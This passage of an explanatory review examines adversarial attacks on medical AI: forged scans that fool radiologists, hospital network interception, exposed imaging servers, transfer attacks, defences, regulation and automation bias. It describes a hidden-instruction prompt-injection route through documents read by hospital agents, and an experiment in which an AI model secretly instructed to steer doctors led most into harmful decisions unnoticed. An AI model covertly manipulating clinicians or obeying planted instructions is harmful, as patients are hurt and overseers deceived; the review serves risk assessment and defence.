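No reader reported cancer in the ten untouched healthy scans, so careless reading did not cause the errors on the altered scans. For removals, the radiologists' counts add up to 81 of 90, or 90%. Mirsky and colleagues give 94% in one place in their text and 95.8% in another, perhaps because they counted individual nodules. They also describe the software as completely fooled, although it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose nodules they had removed.

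The researchers next told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists' accuracy was 61% at detecting added tumours and 39% at detecting removals, though these percentages are rough because there were so few scans. One radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of the added tumours, which suggests that training could help.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, automatically pasting real tumours into ten healthy scans. The same radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours had visible edges, cut across airways and did not match the noise around them.

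The experiment used forged findings, so it provides little evidence about faint noise. But it shows that someone who can alter a scan before anyone reads it may not need faint noise, because a forgery can deceive both the radiologist and the software.

### An authorised test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether they could reach scans in a real hospital, with its permission. They got into the radiology department and connected a small device to the imaging network in 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner sent the images across the network twice, and the device could read them both times, although one connection was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes, the device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

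The researchers reported the weaknesses to the hospital and its PACS supplier. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". Some hospitals also had old equipment that did not support it.

This is strong evidence about that one hospital. But the study never tested the whole attack at once, because no radiologist made a diagnosis from a forged scan that had travelled through the hospital's network. The researchers also had to enter the building, which exposes an attacker to cameras and witnesses that a remote attack would avoid.

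### Imaging systems on the open internet

Attackers can reach some imaging systems over the internet. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) describe a search they ran in January 2026 for internet-connected systems that use DICOM. They found 6,646 addresses that appeared to do so and discarded 2,625 as likely decoys or faulty responses. That left 4,021 systems, of which 3,979 accepted a connection from a stranger without requiring a password. None of these 3,979 used encryption, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

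For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues went no further than a harmless connection test. They presumed that any system that accepted the test would also let an attacker read or alter images. A scan from October 2025 suggests that this presumption is too broad. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 4,500 DICOM services that answered the same kind of test, but only 1,780 (about 40%) gave access to patient data. They checked access by requesting a single record and looking only at whether the request worked.

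An attacker who can read data may not be able to change it. Brüggemann and colleagues came closest to testing this with HL7 messages, which can carry test results and drug doses. They found 917 HL7 services on the internet, none of which used a genuine login. To avoid touching real records, they queried each service for a fictional patient, but most could not process the query because systems use HL7 mainly to send new information. The researchers therefore assumed that outsiders could alter data on almost all of these services, but they did not try. A service might still discard a message about an unknown patient or hold it for a person to check.

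Other counts of exposed imaging systems are of the same order of magnitude. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Organizations Exposing Patient Data Via Poorly Secured DICOM Servers* reports that the security company TrendAI found 3,627 in late 2025, a third of them in the United States. Only about five servers (0.14%) used standard encryption. The owners TrendAI could identify included 231 healthcare organisations. *Your MRI is Online* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, reports more than 30 exposed systems in the United Kingdom. These counts do not measure the share of hospitals at risk, because well-protected hospitals do not appear in such searches.

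The set of exposed systems also changes quickly. About half of those that Yaben and colleagues found in January were unreachable by April, before the researchers had warned anyone. They attribute this mainly to temporary systems and changing addresses. After the warnings, fewer than 5% of the changes they observed made a system meaningfully safer.

There is less evidence about what intruders do with such access. From November 2024 to August 2025, Brüggemann and colleagues ran a decoy that imitated a medical system. It received 3,425 DICOM requests, of which 87% were connection tests, 12% were searches for patients, and about ten were something else. Nobody contacted its HL7 services. This pattern fits people looking for data to steal or mapping the internet better than it fits people trying to alter scans. However, a skilled attacker might have recognised the decoy and left.

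Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but this claim is hard to establish without such data.

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from SIIM and the American College of Radiology (ACR), is the current professional guidance. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it replaces guidance from 2019 and recommends encryption, firewalls, regular updates, a list of permitted programs and repeated staff training. These measures would hinder someone trying to alter scans as much as someone trying to steal them,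 but they would not stop a clinic from altering its own images before submitting them.

### What laboratory attacks assume

An attacker who reaches the data must still alter it in a way that fools the installed model. The most successful laboratory attacks depend on conditions that a real attacker may not be able to meet.

White-box attacks require access to the model's parameters. The supplier has them, and an attacker might get them by stealing a copy or targeting a model whose weights are public. A technologist who can open every scan in the archive usually can't access a commercial model's parameters.

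Researchers often pass the altered pixel values straight to the network, which gives them exact control over its input. An attacker who alters a stored scan has to allow for everything the product does to the image before it reaches the network, such as cropping, resizing and choosing a display window.

Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. A clinic that sends an insurer 500 images a year would need up to two years to make that many queries, and the insurer might replace its model in the meantime. Someone who bought the same product could query their own copy as often as they liked.

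*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, by Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, drops two of these assumptions. Their attacker does not know the target model's weights and cannot query the model, so they can only use a transfer attack from a substitute model. But the attacker can still feed altered images directly into the network.

### How well attacks transfer between medical models

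Developers of medical models often start with a network already trained, or "pretrained", on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then train it on medical images. Bortsova and colleagues suspected that two models pretrained on the same images would make similar mistakes, which would help an attacker who has to guess. They tested this on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, changing each pixel by at most about 2.5 grey levels in an 8-bit image.

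The table gives AUROC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The target and the substitute learned from the same images.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained target, substitute trained from scratch, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
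| Target trained from scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both trained from scratch, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both trained from scratch, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, an attacker who correctly guessed both the model's architecture and its pretraining did as well as one who had the weights. When the attacker guessed both wrong, the attack lowered AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.86. Pretraining also helped the attacker on chest X-rays, but less. On lymph node images, however, attacks transferred better between models trained from scratch.

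Bortsova and colleagues noticed that the effect was strongest where pretraining had improved the models most. They suggest that these models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet, and so separate healthy from diseased images in similar ways. The lymph-node models gained nothing from pretraining, which fits this explanation, but three kinds of image are too few to confirm it.

To check that the damage came from the pattern and not just from added noise, the researchers shuffled each perturbation's changes onto random pixels. At this budget, the shuffled noise left AUROC almost unchanged.

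The attack's success also depended on the attacker's training data. For retinal models trained from scratch with the same architecture, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44 when the target and the attacker's substitute model were trained on the same images. AUROC fell only to 0.56 when the substitute was trained on images of different patients from the same collection, and only to 0.75 when it was trained on half as many of those images. Using data from another hospital, with different cameras and patients, might make the attack even less effective, but the researchers did not test that.

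A hospital or small company might train its model on a few thousand private images. To simulate this, the researchers trained the target model on about 3,900 retinal photographs, a tenth of the usual number, and trained the substitute on a larger set from other patients. The substitutes in this experiment had a different architecture from their targets.

| Target trained on a small private set | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
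|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pretrained, attacked by a pretrained substitute | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| From scratch, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| From scratch, attacked by a substitute trained from scratch | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Attacks on the small models trained from scratch had almost no effect. The retinal result is not very reassuring, because a model with an AUROC of 0.61 is hardly useful anyway. The lymph-node model is a better example of one that is both useful and hard to attack in this way.

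These results weaken the common claim that medical models are especially easy to fool. That claim relies largely on white-box attacks, in which a tiny change to the input is enough to fool the model. In the black-box tests by Bortsova and colleagues, the noise became visible before the attacks reached their full effect.

The researchers recommend that developers keep a deployed model's architecture and training data private and avoid standard components where they can, but still publish how they tested the model. Secrecy has few drawbacks, but avoiding pretraining can make a model much less accurate. On the small retinal set, it reduced AUROC from 0.88 to 0.61, a loss that affects every patient, even without an attack.

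### What processing does to a perturbation

A product may shrink a scan before its model processes it. For example, it might reduce an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 by averaging each block of 16 pixels into one. If an attacker raises or lowers each original pixel by 0.01, choosing each direction independently, the changes within a block partly cancel. The averaged pixel then typically changes by 0.01 ÷ √16 = 0.0025, a quarter of the original change. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can change all 16 pixels in the same direction, so that the averaged pixel changes by the full 0.01.

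Lossy compression discards fine detail, which makes up most of faint noise, so it may remove much of a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. An attacker who knows the compression settings can try to use coarser patterns that survive, though these may also be easier to see. Processing therefore mainly hinders attackers who don't know what steps it involves.

There is some direct evidence that perturbations in scans can be fragile. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska added faint random noise, about three times as strong as a typical perturbation, to attacked images, the models almost always returned to their original answers for the clean images. But many of the attacked images were probably only just past the cutoff. Chen and colleagues' attacks on heart tracings also still worked after simulated filtering.

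Neither result comes from a product that a regulator has cleared for diagnosis. Finlayson, Joel, Sun, Bortsova and their colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves, and Mirsky and colleagues used published competition software. The commercial systems that Clusmann, Lee and their colleagues deceived were general-purpose language models. A test on a cleared imaging product, with its own processing left in place, would be much better evidence on whether an attacker can fool a model in use. Until someone publishes one, the transfer results support only a cautious estimate. An attack could well work on a pretrained model with a familiar design, but on an unfamiliar one it might fail without the attacker finding out in time.

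### Training a model on attacked images

Developers can make a model harder to fool by attacking it throughout its training. Mądry and colleagues expressed this method, called adversarial training, as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches the allowed set *S* for the change δ that maximizes the model's loss on an image *x* with the correct label *y*. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to minimize the average of that worst loss over the training images. In practice, the software perturbs each batch of images by projected gradient descent and trains on the perturbed versions. If the attack takes 20 steps, each round of training needs roughly 21 times as much computation as ordinary training.

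Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary images. For example, one strong clue, such as a visible mass, might give the right answer for 90% of patients, while thousands of faint clues in the scan's texture together give the right answer for 99%. Ordinary training uses the faint clues, but an attacker can reverse all of them at once with small changes to the image. Adversarial training therefore teaches the model to ignore them, which leaves it right for 90% of patients with or without an attack.

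Mądry and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on small everyday photographs. After ordinary training, the largest network they tested was 95.2% accurate on clean images and 3.5% accurate under attack. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under attack. Later researchers have improved on both figures, largely by using far more training data, which is often scarce in medicine.

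If a hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year suffered the same fall in accuracy on clean images, its model would make 790 more mistakes a year in exchange for protection against an attack that might never happen. That might be worthwhile for an insurer whose model reads images from clinics with a financial interest in the result, but it would be hard to justify for a hospital whose radiologists read every scan anyway.

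Adversarial training also protects only against changes like those in the set *S*. For example, the digit model of Mądry and colleagues failed on altered backgrounds. Bortsova and colleagues describe all existing defences as only partly effective and recommend combining several.

### What regulators ask of manufacturers

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new applications for connected medical devices since 29 March 2023. It requires manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale, keep the device reasonably secure and list its software components. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, revised in June 2025 to address this law, recommends that manufacturers model likely threats and test their devices against them.

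These rules concern the security of the whole device. The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI. The draft lists poisoning and evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. It recommends that manufacturers provide evidence that their controls work, but it doesn't specify how large a perturbation a model must withstand. FDA guidance is not binding, unlike the law it explains.

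Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output. This must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Most AI that helps to diagnose patients counts as high-risk, because an outside body must assess it under the EU's rules on medical devices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. At the end of 2026, medical devices therefore did not yet have to meet Article 15, although the existing rules on medical devices already required protection against unauthorised access.

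Neither set of rules guarantees that hospitals run secure systems. Yaben and colleagues argue that every vulnerable system they found must be either an uncertified product used unlawfully or a certified one that its owner runs without following its security instructions. This overlooks older equipment, which may have been approved long before the current requirements. Section 524B does not apply to devices already on sale unless the manufacturer submits a new application. The researchers could confirm uncertified software in a medical setting in only 85 cases.

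### Whether AI agents lower the skill needed

An attacker who obtains a scan still has to know how to perturb it. AI agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, may now be able to perturb it for them. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested three language models on the defensive version of this task. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a set of patient data and a written description of four security tests. It had up to 40 commands to write all the code, run the tests and combine the results into a score.

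The clinical models predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of numbers. One of the four tests was the fast gradient sign method. Another changed records step by step towards the opposite prediction, using only the model's outputs. The other two measured whether someone could tell whose records were in the training data and whether the model's predicted probabilities were accurate.

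| Model | Successful runs (of 18) | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | $27 |

GPT-4.1 completed an audit for about 44 cents. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, sometimes stopped before writing its report, submitted an empty file or got the final sum wrong. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so a lack of programming skill now does little to stop someone from running a published attack.

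The experiment provides less evidence about attacking a hospital. An agent succeeded if it measured the model's weaknesses correctly, even when the attack failed. Eniolade also gave the agents the model file, the data and an outline of the methods, which a real attacker would have the most trouble obtaining. The agents did not have to hide the changes from a clinician, keep a record medically believable or get past a product's processing. The same low price could help a hospital test a model before installing it, if the supplier provided access.

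Agents that work inside hospitals could also make access easier. In MedicalExpo's *Do No Harm* (2026), the radiologist Brendan Kelly warns that an agent may read outside documents and scan headers while holding permission to open records or act in other systems. An outsider could then use the agent's permissions without a password by hiding an instruction in one of those documents. Kelly recommends reducing an agent's permissions to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. An agent reading a referral letter from an outside clinic would then have no more access to the image archive than the clinic has.

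## Whether a wrong prediction changes a patient's care

If an attacker changes a patient's data unnoticed and makes a model's output wrong, the patient's care changes only if a person or other software acts on that output. Hospitals use models in four main ways, and false positives and false negatives have different effects in each.

| Use of the model | False "healthy" | False "ill" |
|---|---|---|
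| Advising a clinician | The clinician may miss a disease they would have found alone | The clinician may order needless tests or treatment |
| Ordering a worklist | An urgent scan waits among the routine ones | A routine scan jumps the queue and delays the others |
| Raising an alarm | No alarm sounds | Staff hurry to a patient who doesn't need them, and may trust the next alarm less |
| Acting without review | The patient goes home and nobody looks | The software usually refers the patient to a clinician, who can find the mistake |

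*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes commercial tools, including one that checks a single CT scan for 14 urgent conditions and another that detects a type of heart attack from an ECG. A tool can also give its advice as a draft report. Aidoc has one that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The FDA has given it a breakthrough device designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool.

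When software that orders worklists or raises alarms wrongly labels a patient healthy, the patient mostly loses the benefit of being flagged and waits about as long as they would have before the hospital bought the software. The effect is worse if staff have come to rely on the software, for example by leaving unflagged scans until the end of a shift.

A false prediction of illness takes up staff time even when staff catch the error. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its detections are real.

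### The argument that a clinician makes the attack harmless

Many people assume that a wrong output can do little harm while a clinician makes the final decision. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A clinician looks at the case before anyone acts on the model's output.
2. The evidence in front of the clinician still shows the truth.
3. The clinician judges that evidence as well as they would have without the model.
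4. If their judgement conflicts with the model's output, they follow their judgement.
5. They do all this in time to help the patient.

If all five premises are true, an attacked patient gets the same care as they would have without the model. But each premise can be false. Software may act without a clinician's review. A faint perturbation usually leaves the evidence in a scan intact, but a forged finding or an edited potassium result misleads the clinician as well as the model.

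Researchers have tested whether doctors make worse judgements when a computer shows them a wrong suggestion than when it shows none. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often readers chose the correct category.

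| Readers | Number | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but even these readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was incorrect.

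The drop probably overstates the harm. It compares good advice with bad advice, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions that helped. Readers who chose a neighbouring category were also counted as wrong, though the patient might have received the same care. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. But readers might trust a product more if it made fewer mistakes, and then be less likely to question a rare wrong answer.

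In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with real commercial software. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the software had misread.

When readers used the software, their median sensitivity on the 14 cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six. On the 14 healthy mammograms it had wrongly marked, the share they correctly judged healthy rose from 21% to 39%.

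The second result is surprising, but one published example suggests a reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading without AI. The software put three marks on it, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and two readers then marked anything suspicious. The low scores may have reassured the others. An attacker who wants a false "ill" prediction to change care might therefore need a high score as well as a mark.

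The readers always worked alone first, so they may have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms with the software because they had become less willing to call patients back by the second round. Eye-tracking gives some support to automation bias. On the missed cancers, readers looked at fewer points per second with the software than without it, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47).

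The software also made these mistakes without an attack, on cancers that experienced readers often missed too. An attacker can make a model miss an obvious cancer, but a radiologist would be more likely to see it. The attack is most dangerous when the cancer is subtle, because that is when the radiologist most needs the model's help.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports that in a study from Milan, readers changed their decisions to follow deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

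One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the radiologist has reached their own. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls this the cheapest available protection. It would help the radiologist judge the scan independently, although they could still change their mind after seeing the model's answer.

The law may push doctors to follow the AI's prediction. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the disease, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors also blamed the doctor after learning how often the AI was wrong.

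In those trials the AI was right. If an attack makes the AI wrongly label a patient "ill", a doctor who dismisses the result does the patient no harm and has little to fear from a jury, but the doctor can't know at the time that the result is false. Ordering another scan is safer for the doctor, and it means the attack has slightly changed the patient's care.

### Doctors advised by language models

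Language models can produce reasons as well as answers, which could make a mistake either more persuasive or easier to spot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

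Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

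Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, and a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

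The traffic light would probably work less well against an attacker who altered the patient's record. The researchers put errors into one model's advice, and the other models could judge that advice independently. If all four models read the same forged laboratory result, they may all agree on the wrong diagnosis, as the teams of AI agents tested by Sakib and colleagues often did.

The strongest evidence of deliberate manipulation appeared in October 2026. *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions* (Yesil, 2026) summarised an experiment from *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 225 doctors from 42 countries, all with expertise in the intensive care of brain injury and disease. Each doctor made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment while talking to an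 AI model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer the doctors towards the correct option in some cases and a harmful one in others. Experts had agreed on the correct and harmful options in advance.

| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Neither | 15% | 26% |
| Doctors who made at least one harmful decision (of 225) | 21 | 190 |

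Earlier trials used fixed errors, whereas this model could keep following its instructions throughout a conversation. The doctors were also working in their own field, and more experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 doctors who made a harmful decision when the AI had harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two doctors said they suspected systematic steering.

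This experiment is strong evidence against relying on doctors to notice manipulation. It is weaker evidence about imperceptible changes to patient data, because the researchers controlled the model's instructions. A hospital's software supplier could do the same, but someone who can only perturb a scan could not. A perturbed scan normally produces one wrong score, without any further arguments to persuade a doctor who doubts it. An instruction hidden in a patient's record might give an outsider similar influence over a chatbot, but the experiment did not test that.

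Doctors don't always take a model's advice, even when it is good. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access would have gained most of those 16 points if they had copied the model's answers. Doctors may also ignore a model when its prediction is wrong.

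*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors in real consultations had copied the chatbot's assessments. Software could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt its assessments. But copying would leave little trace if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached without it. Testing how doctors respond to wrong advice would be more informative, but nobody could ethically do this with real patients.

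### How often a flipped triage score delays treatment

A worklist tests whether the clinician acts in time. Suppose a patient with bleeding in the brain has a CT scan. The hospital's software would have moved the scan to the top of the list, but an attacker has perturbed it and it stays in the ordinary queue. The following figures are assumptions:

- 5% of scans at the top of the list wait more than an hour, compared with 40% of the others.
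- Staff sometimes override the software and move an unflagged scan to the top, perhaps because the patient looks very ill. The probability that they do so is *o*.

The probability of a wait of more than an hour is then

$$P = 0.05\,o + 0.40\,(1-o)$$

Without the attack it would have been 5%.

| Staff override the score | Wait over an hour | Increase caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 8.5% | 3.5 points |
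| Two thirds of the time | 16.7% | 11.7 points |
| Half the time | 22.5% | 17.5 points |
| Never | 40% | 35 points |

The two-thirds figure comes from the Milan study, in which readers followed wrong advice in about a third of cases. It may be too high for a worklist, because those readers saw both an image and a recommendation and could disagree. An unflagged scan looks like every other unflagged scan in the list, so staff would question it only if something else prompted them to, such as the patient's symptoms or a bleed that the technologist happened to see.

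Staff are also more likely to override the software for some patients than others. They would probably move an unconscious patient's scan up the queue whatever the software's output. The attack would do the most damage to a patient whose only symptom is a headache, because that patient depends more on the software.

A delay does not always harm the patient. If one in five of these delays led to a worse outcome, the attack would cause harm in about 2.3% of cases at the two-thirds override rate, which makes it an unreliable way to hurt one chosen person. At the same rates, an intruder who altered the scans of 100 patients with brain bleeds would cause about 12 long delays and two or three worse outcomes.

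False "ill" results could delay more people at once. If an intruder makes the software flag 20 healthy scans and the only radiologist on duty takes five minutes to read each, an emergency patient queued behind them waits 100 minutes, even though the radiologist correctly dismisses all 20.

### Systems that act without a clinician's review

Some systems already issue results that no clinician checks, and others are close to doing so.

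| System | Where and since when | What it does alone | What it sends to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore, for diabetic eye disease | United States, 2018 | Tells patients without significant disease to return in a year | Patients with signs of more than mild disease |
| ChestLink, for chest X-rays | Europe, 2022 | Reports X-rays with no abnormality | All other X-rays |
| Vara, for breast screening | Europe, September 2026 | Reports clearly normal mammograms | All other mammograms |
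| Doctronic, for repeat prescriptions | Utah, pilot from January 2026 | Will renew routine prescriptions, once doctors stop reviewing them | Requests that need more attention |

The dates for the three imaging systems are when regulators authorised them, which doesn't show how many hospitals use them in this way. The newest approval, reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), covers 32 European countries, according to Blake. Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026) reports that most European programmes have two people read every mammogram, and that Vara estimates about 97% of the examinations are normal. Vara (2026) says its technology is used in more than half of Germany's organised breast screening, but it made that claim three months before it had permission to report mammograms without a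 radiologist.

All three imaging systems act alone only when they find nothing important. A false positive therefore leads to a referral or takes up some of a radiologist's time, but a false negative closes the case without a clinician's review. A woman whose cancer the software misses may not have another mammogram for two years.

An attacker may have to push the score further than in most laboratory tests, because the software clears only mammograms that look clearly normal. In the simple linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, a total above zero means "disease". Moving a scan from +0.5 to just under zero requires changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.0025. If the software clears a scan only when the total is below −1, the attacker has to change each pixel by slightly more than 0.0075, three times as much. This would hinder a weak transfer attack more than a white-box one. The white-box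 attacks by Finlayson and colleagues made their models almost completely confident in the wrong answer.

If software clears a scan without a human reading it, the attack can work even when the change is visible, as long as the image passes any automatic checks. A faint change still helps the attacker avoid discovery later, since a radiologist may open the old mammogram to compare it with the next one or to find out why the screening programme missed a cancer.

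Prescription renewal relies on different data. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's renewal chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. The patient supplies much of this information, so a believable false answer could mislead the chatbot even without a calculated perturbation.

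Doctronic doesn't hold a medical licence. Utah waived the state laws that would have prevented the pilot, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. In March 2026, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to full automation soon.

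## Whether anyone gains more this way than by simpler means

Doctors, hospitals and insurers have an ongoing financial interest in what a model predicts. In the United States, an insurer that refuses a claim keeps money the hospital would have earned. In *Science* in 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that this conflict made health care a plausible setting for adversarial attacks outside the laboratory. Insurers were using machine learning on more and more of the billions of claims they handle each year, and the data come from those seeking payment.

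The article relies mainly on existing practices in health care. One is upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service or diagnosis than the true one, and the article calls it "rampant". Its other examples range from documented practice to pure speculation.

| Example | What someone gains | Status in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoding | A higher payment | Observed |
| Exaggerating how long an anaesthetic lasted | A higher payment | Observed |
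| Leaving out the code for metabolic syndrome | Payment of a claim the insurer might refuse | A professional society recommended it |
| Altering a picture of a mole | Payment for removing it | Hypothetical |
| Typing special codes or phrases into a record | Approval of an opioid prescription | Hypothetical |
| Adding noise to images from a drug trial | A better trial result | Hypothetical |

The mole example is a prediction about how cheating would escalate. Suppose an insurer runs each picture through a melanoma classifier before paying for a removal. Dishonest clinics would first send pictures of other patients' moles. The insurer would respond with audits or software that checks whether the picture belongs to the right patient. Clinics would turn to imperceptible noise only after the insurer had added these checks.

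In the opioid example, the attacker may mean well. Insurers were already using risk scores to refuse some opioid prescriptions. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the drug and knows which words will get it approved. A drug company could also have mixed motives if it "adjusted" a borderline result for a product that could save lives.

All the documented examples involve billing information that people chose by judgement or by trial and error. These examples show that motives exist, but none involves a calculated perturbation, and the article acknowledges that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack in health care.

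### The lead author's own doubts

Finlayson published *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* just before the policy paper's official publication date, partly out of worry that readers would take the paper out of context. When asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" Finlayson's bigger worries included models that fail on new groups of patients, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis.

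Finlayson also thought attacks on images weren't very realistic yet, because he had found no insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything. Attacks meant to hurt patients also seemed unlikely. Researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and few people seemed motivated to do it.

Finlayson defended the claims examples more firmly. Several codes may fit the same procedure, and doctors told Finlayson that insurers gave them no formal feedback on why a combination of codes had failed. Hospitals were spending up to $99,000 per doctor per year on billing, and some were investing in software to optimise it. By the FAQ's broad definition, a clinic that tries different codes until one gets past an insurer's model is already carrying out an adversarial attack, though technically "a fairly boring one".

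### Attacks and workarounds

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Tom Slee objected that the same edit to an input can be an attack that causes a model to make a mistake or a workaround that corrects one. If an insurer's model wrongly refuses a treatment a patient needs, a doctor who rewords the request may be fixing the error. Slee compared this with welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' details in ways that brought an automated system's decisions closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law.

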